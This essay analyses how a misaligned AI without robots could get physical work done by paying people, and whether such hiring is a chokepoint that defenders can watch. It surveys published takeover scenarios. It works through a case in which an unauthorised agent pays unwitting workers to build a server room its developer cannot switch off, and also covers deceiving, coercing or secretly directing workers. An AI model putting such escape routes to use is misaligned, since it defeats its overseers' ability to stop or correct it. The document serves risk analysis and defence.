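# Paid human labor as a misaligned AI's means of physical action before capable robots

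## What it means for an AI to work through paid people

One way an AI system that exists only as software could get physical work done is by paying people to do it. The idea comes from the study of AI risk, where writers have long asked how a system with no body could change the world against the wishes of the people who built it. Robots may one day be able to do this work, but until then people have to do it, and paying them is the usual way to get it done.

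A program acts by sending signals. It can write an email, move money between accounts or restart a server on another continent because a machine at the other end carries out the instruction. A signal achieves nothing where no such machine exists, so a failed power supply stays in its rack until a technician removes it. An AI system depends on this kind of work to keep running, because people maintain the chips, buildings and electricity supply it needs.

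AI could make planning abundant while physical labor stays scarce. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined a system able to do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. Adapting numbers from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5 or 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky offered this as a simplified example, and the inputs are guesses, but on any numbers of this kind, none of the new workers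 could do physical tasks themselves.

### Takeover, loss of control and misuse

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. A misaligned agent can therefore order work that no human wanted.

"AI takeover" is the most extreme thing such a system might attempt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term for the risk that advanced AI is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper lists human takeover, by whoever controls the most powerful AI, as a separate danger. Karnofsky used "defeat" literally, to mean that humanity is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and did not count subtle manipulation.

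Loss of control is a wider term, and experts have not agreed on its meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording does not require the loss to be permanent.

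Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the European definition with many others and found no consensus. One of the others, from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They then plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), with economic cost as a rough stand-in for both. They used the plot to distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

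The number of people an AI would need depends heavily on the degree of loss of control. An agent that rents a few servers through a contractor, and keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, might need one person for an afternoon. A system that stays out of control permanently needs people or machines to maintain its hardware indefinitely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole incident-response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the 2026 definition. Dependence on human workers bears directly on that distinction, because people have some way to regain control as long as the AI needs workers who can stop working.

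How likely any of this is remains in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that expert opinion varies greatly and that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak and on that basis recommends that institutions keep monitoring the component abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on evidence that current systems already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Hiring people is one of the component abilities, and it can be studied without first settling how likely catastrophe is.

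Misuse differs from all of these. If a criminal tells an AI system to find a courier for stolen goods, a human chose the goal, and the police have a human to look for. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, shows that the 2026 report places loss of control among malfunctions and treats misuse separately. This distinction is hard to apply when screening orders, because the courier may receive the same message whether a human or the AI chose the goal.

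A work order is a request for paid work or goods, such as a gig posting, a freelance contract or a manufacturing order. An AI-originated order is a work order that an AI system both decided to place and wrote, with or without a human's permission. Many of these are harmless, as when a company lets an agent book its own repairs. An unauthorised AI order is an AI-originated order that no responsible human approved, and defenders most want to find this kind. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and either can lead to an unauthorised order. For example, an agent with no hidden goal might order forty pallets of cable by mistake.

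### Ways to obtain human help

The easiest helper to imagine is the unwitting worker, who does a paid task without knowing what it serves or who the principal is (the person, organisation or system on whose behalf the task is done). This ignorance is normal in working life. Couriers seldom know what is in the box, and an electrician who wires a rented unit has little reason to ask what the tenant will run there. The work can also be substantial. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky raised the possibility that unwitting humans might manufacture robots with hidden back doors through which AI systems could later take control.

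Other people might take the money knowing what they are doing. Karnofsky noted that an AI system could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, provided it found humans willing to deal with it. But some of these people may know only part of what they are involved in. A person who offers labor on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, may know that the customer is a machine but not what the errand is for. Agreeing to work for an AI is very different from agreeing to help with a takeover, and it would be a mistake to count the two together.

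An AI might persuade people to help it without paying them, by deceiving them about the facts, winning their sympathy, or convincing them that its cause is right. In one method from the Cold Takes post, an AI that expects to end up in charge sincerely promises to treat its helpers better when it does. This resembles deferred payment, and its value to helpers depends on their believing that the AI will win and keep its word. An AI may also use persuasion to get the means to pay people. Stix and colleagues use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, and "permissions" for its authorisations to use them. A payment account would be an affordance, and a spending limit would be a permission. They warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of each.

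Coercion relies on threats, especially blackmail. It is best suited to people who are useful for their position rather than their physical labor. Karnofsky mentioned political leaders and the chief executives of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. Coercion seems a clumsy way to get a server installed, because a threatened worker has a strong reason to go to the police that a worker paid an ordinary fee lacks.

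In the remaining route, an AI directs people whom a firm already employs, so it doesn't need to recruit anyone. Employees do what their firm asks, and the firm may already take its instructions from AI. Karnofsky expected AI systems to become part of high-level decision-making at companies because that would be profitable. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them. A warehouse worker who follows a schedule written by software receives wages from the firm and sees nothing odd. It is hard to settle whether such an instruction is "authorised", since a manager approved the system months ago but nobody approved this particular job.

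In practice an AI would combine these routes. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies, won over by whatever means, rent servers and buy property for the AI in their own names. Anyone they hire afterwards has a human employer with identity papers and a bank account, so one persuaded person could make a whole series of the AI's orders look like ordinary commerce.

Paid labor is thus only one way an AI could get human help. It is unusual in that it needs no special hold over the worker and tends to leave records that somebody could check, such as a job posting, a contract, a money transfer or a delivery address. The other routes matter mainly as substitutes. If platforms and banks made it hard for an AI to hire workers, a capable system could instead try to charm or threaten people, or work through a company that already trusts it. A check on payment therefore protects only to the extent that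 the AI's next-best route is slower, riskier or less reliable.

### One-off tasks and sustaining labor

A one-off task is physical work needed once, such as a delivery or an installation. Sustaining labor is physical work needed continuously to keep AI systems running, including repair, power supply, and chip production. People often conflate the two when arguing about takeover, which matters because they have very different requirements.

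An AI with money could hire someone to carry a server into a rented room, plug it in and leave, and that person's part would be over before anyone thought to ask questions. But drives and cooling fans fail, and the room needs electricity from a working grid, which crews have to repair after storms. The AI could not easily hire all the people who keep a grid running. Over a longer period the chips also wear out or fall behind newer ones, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in existence.

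A misaligned AI might not have to arrange the labor that sustains it while the ordinary economy keeps running. Power workers already supply data centers for wages and would continue without any order from the AI, as long as nobody had a reason to stop. The need for this labor becomes a constraint when people do have a reason to stop, or when the AI's plan would itself remove the workers. The need ends only with what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor.

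### Origins of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI hiring someone by email about twenty years ago in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). A draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August. He was answering the objection, still raised today, that a fast-thinking machine is no great threat because it can act on the world only as fast as it can order human hands to work. Yudkowsky called this a failure of imagination. He argued that many physical processes run far faster than hands do, and that a mind with a lot of thinking time would look for the shortest path to fast equipment of its own.

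In his illustration, an AI designs laboratory products, orders them by mail from commercial suppliers, and finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining them. This would give the AI the beginnings of a molecular manufacturing technology, after which it would need no more people. He thought the whole sequence might conceivably take a week.

Yudkowsky described the story as just something he had thought of, and elsewhere in the chapter he warned that each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. The story is weak evidence about how many people an AI would need, because it reduces the human role to a single errand only by assuming a manufacturing technology that nobody has demonstrated. Without that technology, the AI would have to use ordinary factories, which employ thousands of people.

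Nick Bostrom brought the scenario to many more readers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered an AI with "superpowers", skills far beyond those of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In Bostrom's sequence the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, then acts openly. During the secret preparation, it might get physical work done by hacking robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to act for it, or earning money online and buying services. Bostrom observed that finding a gullible internet user and talking him through simple instructions takes no more than human skill. He thought that one compliant accomplice would probably be enough for the AI to reach the stage at which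 it builds its own physical equipment.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review the guide quotes, disputed a premise of these arguments, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared an AI's relation to humans to a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Participants in the reading group had a similar disagreement about money. One argued that an AI that only traded shares might still be dangerous, since winnings in the trillions would give its masters significant power. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them. An AI could use money to hire people only as long as others kept accepting it.

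Karnofsky's later version drops the superpowers and gives people a larger role. His AI systems are about as capable as humans and win because there are so many of them, so they need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build machines safe from shutdown. Human allies rent it, and willing or unwitting workers help to equip it. It seems that the less extraordinary an AI and its technology are, the more people it has to employ and the longer it has to keep them.

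Two questions remain. The first is how much each step of takeover and loss-of-control scenarios depends on paid people, after accounting for the work an AI could do through hacking, persuasion and existing firms. The second is whether defenders can exploit that dependence. They can do so only if hiring is a chokepoint, meaning a step that most routes to takeover or loss of control must pass through and that defenders can watch or block. Defenders would have much more to watch if the AI needed a workforce every day than if it needed only Bostrom's single accomplice.

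## Which steps of a takeover scenario need paid people

Takeover scenarios tend to leave out the people who would do the physical work. A factory or a robot army appears with no account of who built it. To find out how much a scenario depends on paid people, one has to go through it step by step and add the missing workers.

### Marking the steps

The analysis should start with a list of every physical step, meaning every point at which someone or something must move, build, connect, repair or guard an object. A phrase like "manufacturing robots" covers many steps, which should be listed separately. The list should also continue past the takeover, because the AI's hardware will still need repairs.

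For each step, ask which of these could do it:

- Existing automation: a machine that is already in the right place and takes commands from the AI.
- An obedient institution: an organisation that already acts on the AI's instructions and pays its own staff.
- Stolen access: a break-in to a system that controls a machine or gives workers their instructions.
- A hired person: someone who does the work because the AI placed a new work order, whether with that person or with a firm.

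Obedient institutions and hired people are easy to confuse because both involve paid workers. People count as hired when the AI has to place a new order to get their work. A warehouse company whose staff already follow the AI's schedule is therefore an obedient institution, while a delivery firm that has never dealt with the AI counts as hired, even though its driver is an ordinary employee.

Many steps will have more than one mark. The last question is whether the plan would fail, continue in a slower or riskier form, or be unaffected if nobody accepted the AI's orders.

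In a harsher version of this test, people also walk out of their existing jobs at power companies, chip factories and firms that AI runs. The two versions can give opposite answers. For example, a plan that works entirely through one captured company needs no new hires, but a strike at that company would end it. Someone designing checks on orders should use the milder version, because those checks can block an order but can't make existing employees stop working.

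The procedure assumes that the AI is skilled at planning and deception, which is a large assumption. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before doomsday became possible, including long-term autonomous planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. Assuming the AI has these abilities makes it possible to examine the need for labor separately.

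### Published scenarios compared

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post contains two scenarios, which differ in their need for paid people. In the first, people have deployed AI systems in huge numbers, but most of the servers sit in a few places that humans could attack or switch off. The AI systems would therefore try to secure the "headquarters" described earlier, and having human allies buy property is only one way to do so. They might instead exploit security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and use its server farm for themselves while appearing to work for the company. Karnofsky called this "fakery", and it counts as stolen access. If AI systems already operate military drones, they might use them to defend territory or make a deal with a government.

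An AI that could hire nobody could still use the fakery route, but it would be running in a building that someone else owns and can enter. Hired people matter more at the next stage, when the AI has to build factories, robots and weapons from its headquarters. Karnofsky did not say who would build the first robots, apart from the allied or unwitting humans mentioned earlier.

In the second scenario, people have kept human-level AI scarce, and a single system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. It recruits a few human allies, earns money and keeps adding server space. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting servers to run trading strategies. The early part of this plan could go ahead without any hired workers, because the allies sign documents and hold accounts while the server companies' own staff do almost all the physical work. Karnofsky noted that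 a customer can usually rent server time without appearing in person, so an AI might manage it by impersonating a customer.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the scenario he considered the most likely route to catastrophe. It involves no special hiring. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centers. They also design robots, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. The danger is that all of them, including those responsible for law enforcement, might turn against people at the same time. Almost every physical step falls under "obedient institution" or "existing automation".

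Christiano did not say how much of the lifting people would still do in those warehouses. If they do a lot of it, his scenario could still happen under a ban on AIs hiring people, but a mass walkout might stop it. He was also describing a future economy. When asked about the present, he said people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning turned on humanity at once.

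AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, and in the one called "race" a misaligned AI takes over. The United States government spreads the AI through its military and administration, partly because it fears losing to China. The government then uses the AI to industrialise quickly and build robots, and the AI releases a bioweapon only once there are enough of them. The co-author who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put the earliest date for such a move at 2030, after the AI has automated enough of the economy "to survive without us". In the closing chapter, which Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027* page quotes, drones hunt down the survivors.

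In AI 2027, the AI has little reason to recruit anyone. An earlier chapter follows a misaligned system called Agent-4, which does not try to escape from its data center. As long as it looks trustworthy, its developer keeps giving it more responsibility, including the design of its own successor. People presumably build the first robot factories, but they work for companies backed by the government. An investigator looking for unauthorised AI orders would find none, because humans in authority also wanted the robots.

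Recruited people play a larger part in the scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control, gets money and acts in the physical world through people it reaches online. Some of the work takes place in a biology laboratory. Sable then releases an engineered virus that leaves people with cancer. These early steps need people whom Sable has hired, fooled or won over. After the virus, the world is short of workers, and institutions voluntarily hand more and more jobs to AI systems and robots, much as they do in *AI 2027*. If nobody would take Sable's money, the laboratory step could fail unless persuasion or threats worked as well as pay.

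For a 2025 study, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to disprove its own hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third method, making a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, would require industrial-scale chemical manufacturing.

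Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things in all of these cases: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. The AI would therefore need human help at the start but have to be able to do without it by the end. According to a passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, physical capability depends on either human assistance or generally capable robots. Vermeer's team expected that, without such robots, the infrastructure that AI runs on would shut down once enough people had died.

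*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair objection to the study's conclusion about extinction, but it weakens the finding about labor less, because a fourth method would also need people or machines to do physical work. A more serious limitation is that the study considers only extinction. An AI that seized power and kept people alive could also keep them working, so it would not need to manage without human labor.

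| Scenario | Who does most of the physical work | Where hired people matter | If nobody accepts the AI's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, many AI systems | Allies, factory workers, later robots | Equipping a headquarters and building machines | The AI can hide on a company's servers but has trouble arming itself |
| Cold Takes, few AI systems | Staff of server companies | Very little at first | Early growth continues if the AI can pass as a customer |
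| Christiano | Firms and infrastructure that AI already runs | No particular step | The plan carries on |
| AI 2027, race ending | Industry with government backing, then robots | No particular step | The plan carries on |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Recruited people, then institutions and robots | Early errands and laboratory work | The plan stalls unless persuasion or threats replace pay |
| RAND's study, as told in Scientific American | People who help knowingly or not, then machines | Making and spreading the means of killing | The plan stalls without other human help or capable robots |

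Hired people matter most when the AI moves early and in secret, and least when society has already given it control of the economy. The table doesn't show how likely each outcome is. The stories were written to make particular points, so two rows marked "carries on" don't make that outcome twice as likely as one row would.

### Lee's objection that software has no hands

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the need for physical work is a much bigger obstacle than most of these authors allow. In his newsletter, Understanding AI, he pointed out that few robots, if any, had the agility to repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Power and networks depend on this work. Lee also argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, however intelligent they are, and that a rogue AI would begin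 with none of these.

After a reader brought up Karnofsky's post, Lee considered how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would build an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would have to find a large workforce with the right skills. These people would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need a port and an airport before anyone could start building the factory, and the sudden deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops around the world might produce many small arms, but Lee thought a global war would take heavier equipment, which needs larger sites.

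This is a good argument against the robot-army step in the Cold Takes post, but it is much weaker against modest projects. Nobody needs to meet a chief executive before renting out a storeroom, and a technician installing ordinary servers has nothing alarming to discover.

Other readers replied that people already do what computers tell them. One gave the example of Amazon fulfillment centers, where staff take items off shelves and pack them following a computer's instructions. An AI in control of that computer could send any product to any address without the staff noticing. An AI inside a mapping service could likewise send large numbers of drivers wherever it chose. The reader concluded that the AI needs only systems that millions of people already trust, not loyal conspirators. Officials also trust such systems. A police officer who looks someone up and sees an arrest warrant on the screen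 will normally make the arrest without asking who entered the warrant.

Lee found the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and toy drones could lead to control of the world. This is a real difficulty, because people obey in this way only as long as the request looks like their usual job. A warehouse can ship whatever it has in stock, but it cannot make something that nobody stocks. A database entry can lead an officer to arrest a man, but not to build a power station.

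In the warehouse example, somebody also has to open the parcels when they arrive and assemble the contents. The reader answered that faked phone calls could persuade gullible people to do this. The plan therefore still needs people outside the warehouse, but their work has moved to the last step.

Another reader replied that he could earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. There is no good answer to this for small, ordinary errands. Lee's objection is strongest for work that is large, strange or long-lasting.

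Lee conceded that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them. His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. This is close to the view of Christiano, who assumed a world in which people had failed to do so. One reader objected that Lee's remedy would be costly because it means giving up much of what AI and robots could do in the physical economy. If that cost is high enough, firms will give AI control anyway, and AI's inability to act physically on its own will protect people for less time than Lee hoped.

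### The server-room case

Most published scenarios are too large to test a check on orders against, so a smaller case is more useful. Suppose an agent acting without permission wants to run copies of itself on machines that its developer cannot switch off. It has some money but no robots or human allies. It plans to have unwitting workers install and maintain a few racks of servers in a rented commercial unit.

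| Step | Who or what could do it | If nobody accepts the AI's orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get money and a means of payment | Software alone | No change |
| 2. Present a customer to landlords and suppliers | Software alone if nobody checks identity, otherwise a person | Pointless, since nobody will deal with the customer |
| 3. Rent the unit and collect the keys | A letting agent and a hired person | Fails |
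| 4. Buy the servers and get them to the door | A supplier and a delivery firm | Fails, unless the AI has stolen access to a company's purchasing |
| 5. Receive, unpack and mount them | A hired person | Fails |
| 6. Connect power, cooling and network | A hired electrician or technician | Fails |
| 7. Switch on and set up remote access | A hired technician | Fails |
| 8. Replace broken parts and deal with faults or visitors | Hired people, again and again | The room runs for a while, then declines |
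| 9. Keep electricity, internet service and spare parts available | Staff of utilities and manufacturers | Continues while someone pays the bills |

The list includes the first two steps, which are not physical, because the later ones depend on them. Steps 3 to 7 are one-off tasks. Steps 8 and 9 are sustaining labor, but the AI has to arrange only step 8 for itself because the ordinary economy already supplies the labor for step 9.

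The last column depends on when suppliers and workers begin to refuse. If they refuse from the start, the AI never gets a working server room. If they begin a month after the servers go live, the AI already has a working room, and maintenance problems may take some time to disrupt it.

The marks would change again if a company had spare racks in its own data center and the agent already managed its equipment. The agent could then add an installation to the technicians' ordinary job list, and an obedient institution would carry out steps 3 to 7 instead of hired people. The technicians would do the same work with the same tools, but the agent would send no orders to strangers and leave no record of them on an outside platform.

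### Common errors in marking

A step is automated only if a machine is on the spot, can finish the whole task and can be controlled by the AI. People often mark a step as automated because a capable machine exists somewhere, but a robot arm in a car plant can't lift a server in a rented unit forty miles away. A driverless truck might bring the servers to the right street but couldn't get them through a locked door. A RAND paper on robotics assesses the risk from a potential spread of robots run by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Such robots would automate many steps at once, but only where someone had delivered them.

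An AI that can control a system may still be unable to repair it. One scenario in a separate RAND report gives an AI control over robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. The AI could then close a valve or cut off a district, but it could not dig up a burst pipe unless the robots were good at digging. Stolen access is therefore more useful for sabotage than for keeping a room full of servers running.

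Errors in the other direction make hiring look more important than it is. For example, the engineers at the local power station are paid, and the server room would lose power without them, but they don't count as hired under the procedure because the AI never placed an order with them. Anyone who counts them will conclude that the plan depends on a vast amount of hiring and will expect far too much from a check on freelance platforms.

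A scenario can also mislead by not mentioning workers such as electricians, because the omission doesn't show that the AI could do without them. The summary of *AI 2027* goes from a decision to industrialise to a large stock of robots in a few lines. In reality, people would have to do years of construction work in between, or months if the AI is as capable as the scenario predicts.

Finally, an agent whose plan fails can sometimes reach the same goal another way. Without hired people the server room never opens, but the agent could rent cloud capacity instead, which requires no new physical work because the provider's staff already maintain the machines. The agent would be less independent, since the provider can close the account. Before marking a whole scenario as "fails", one should look for another plan that reaches the same goal and mark its steps too.

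## How many people an AI would need, and for how long

A step marked "hired person" might take one technician an afternoon or thousands of people several decades. To find out which, one has to estimate the labor each step requires and total one-off tasks and sustaining labor separately.

### How to count the labor

The labor needed for a one-off task is the number of people multiplied by the hours each of them works. The total hours determine what the AI has to pay, and the number of people determines how many strangers see part of the job.

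Estimates of sustaining labor are better when they start with the posts that must be filled. A post that someone must fill day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours, so one such post needs about 4.4 people before allowing for holidays and illness. A machine that needs only an occasional visit takes a small fraction of one person's time.

Anyone estimating the number should also state whether it includes people the AI doesn't have to find itself, such as the power company's staff. This choice alone can make two estimates of the same scenario differ a thousandfold.

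Finally, some workers are much harder to replace than others. Within a day, an AI could find another person to unpack boxes. But jobs in the American power and grid industry often require three to four years of training, according to a Goldman Sachs report described in *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026). Needing a few hundred such workers could limit an AI more than needing many thousands of movers.

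### The server room over a year

In the server-room case, an agent pays unwitting workers to install and maintain a few racks in a rented commercial unit. Suppose there are four racks drawing 50 kilowatts in total. The hours given below for one-off tasks are assumptions about a small, ordinary installation.

| Work | People | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the unit and collecting keys | 1 | 4 |
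| Delivery | 2 | 8 |
| Unpacking and mounting the servers | 2 | 32 |
| Power and cooling | 3 | 72 |
| Network and remote access | 1 | 16 |
| All one-off tasks | 9 | 132 |
| Repairs and visits | 2 | 72 to 800 |

The lower figure for repairs assumes two visits a month of three hours each. The upper figure comes from a staffing benchmark in NTL Consulting (2025), which puts the operating staff of a 1 to 5 megawatt data center at 8 to 15 people, or three to eight per megawatt. At the higher ratio, 50 kilowatts would need 0.4 of a full-time worker, or 800 hours a year. This is probably too high, because the benchmark includes people who monitor the systems remotely, which the AI could do itself.

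The whole year therefore takes 11 people and between about 200 and 930 hours of work, less than half of one full-time job. If every figure were three times too low, the total would still be under a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

The AI would need more people if it wanted someone in the room at all times. Alpha Apex Group's *How to Build a Data Center Workforce for 24/7 Operations* gives 2 to 4 technicians per shift for most high-reliability facilities. At 4.4 people per post, that comes to 9 to 18 technicians, roughly in line with NTL Consulting's range. Neither source is strong, since one is a recruiter's blog and the other a consultant's. An AI that could tolerate a few days of downtime would not need constant staffing.

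### A large data center and its power supply

A large data center has few permanent staff. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit body, JLARC, says that a typical 250,000-square-foot building may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract. George Mason University (2026) gives the same figure, but its brief draws on JLARC's work elsewhere, so the figure may not be independent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives a figure of fewer than 200 local jobs, as reported by Fortune (2026).

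Pitcock (2026) gives a much higher number in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, saying that large AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers as operations begin and grow. He is a senior vice president at Oracle, which has an interest in persuading towns to accept data centers. His figure may also include people still building or expanding the site.

Building a data center takes far more labor than running one. According to slides by JLARC, up to 1,500 people can work on a site during construction, and George Mason University puts construction time at 12 to 18 months. If all 1,500 stayed throughout, they would do 1,500 to 2,250 person-years of work, as much as 50 operating staff do in 30 to 45 years. The true figure is lower, because 1,500 is a maximum. Even so, an AI that needed a new data center would need far more labor than one that gained control of an existing one.

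The workers who supply the data center's power are harder to count, because they also serve everyone else. A rough estimate gives the data center a share of the energy workforce equal to its share of electricity use. If it draws 100 megawatts, it uses one five-thousandth of the electricity in the United States, where average use is about 500 gigawatts. Burleigh reports that the American energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, so the data center's share would be 1,700. This overstates the labor behind the electricity, since the 8.5 million include people who produce fuels for other uses.

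On this estimate, about 50 people work inside the building and up to 1,700 full-time workers supply it with energy. Those 1,700 could not keep the data center running by themselves, because a grid needs its control rooms, lines and fuel deliveries all at once, even if most of its customers have gone. The AI would therefore depend on many more people than its share of the electricity suggests.

The count also leaves out the people who make chips and spare parts. Uptime Institute's *The people challenge* (2023) forecast that data centers of all kinds worldwide would need nearly 2.3 million full-time staff by 2025, from designers to operators. Most of the people who sustain AI must therefore work elsewhere, in power, mining, transport and manufacturing.

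### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague. By her definition, an AI population would be self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using whatever chips, power plants, factories and robots it had.

A population of AI systems would have to continually repair its buildings and power supply just to keep running. Growing would be harder. The systems might at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build more power plants.

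To be self-sufficient, an AI would need robots as well as skill. If people chose to keep running the power plants themselves, an AI that knew how to do the work might have no robots in place when it needed them. Cotra doubts that AI would have the skill but lack the robots for more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own production. She also thinks that AI could take over before it was self-sufficient. It might keep control while people still did key physical tasks, or coerce people into building the machines it lacked. It would need to be self-sufficient only before killing everyone.

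In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee later debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee put the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

They also disagreed about how many people an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work the AI tells them to. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was imagining a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots, and Lee still thought that was far too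 few people.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population. Lee did not dispute this, but neither had a count, and Cotra said she would like someone to make one. She thinks the difference between a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 people matters a great deal for judging the risk of takeover. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

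The server-room count of 11 people is consistent with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. The count covers only the people the AI has to find for itself while the ordinary economy supplies everything else, whereas Cotra's guess includes everyone whose work the AI relies on. An AI could not survive the collapse of that economy with only 11 workers. A payroll of a few thousand, though, would be no larger than that of many companies.

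### Their reasons tested

Lee thinks robot hands are a serious obstacle. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do.

A Chinese factory that makes wheel-hub bearings provides evidence for both views. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the factory's humanoid robots could not grip the parts steadily when they arrived. After about 15,000 practice grasps, during which engineers adjusted the software and grip force, they now succeed more than 98 percent of the time, which supports Cotra. But the task is narrow, and each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 seconds for a skilled person. About a dozen robots handled some 60,000 parts in a year. If each part took one load, one skilled person could have done the same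 work in 250 hours. The article also reports that wiring assembly and welding in car production are likely to stay beyond such robots for at least eight years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that hardware is not what holds robots back. It points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple split-hook prostheses. In both cases, skilled control makes up for a crude hand. Lee himself accepted that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore seem likely to delay automation rather than prevent it.

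Lee's point about repairs is stronger. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth buying. He compared humanoids with Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere.

The number of people an AI would need depends heavily on how reliable its robots are. Suppose it runs a million robots, and each breakdown takes a person two hours to fix. If every robot breaks down once a week, repairs would take 50,000 full-time workers. If every robot breaks down once a year, they would take about 1,000. Better reliability alone would bring the number down to the level that worries Cotra, and robots that could repair each other would lower it further.

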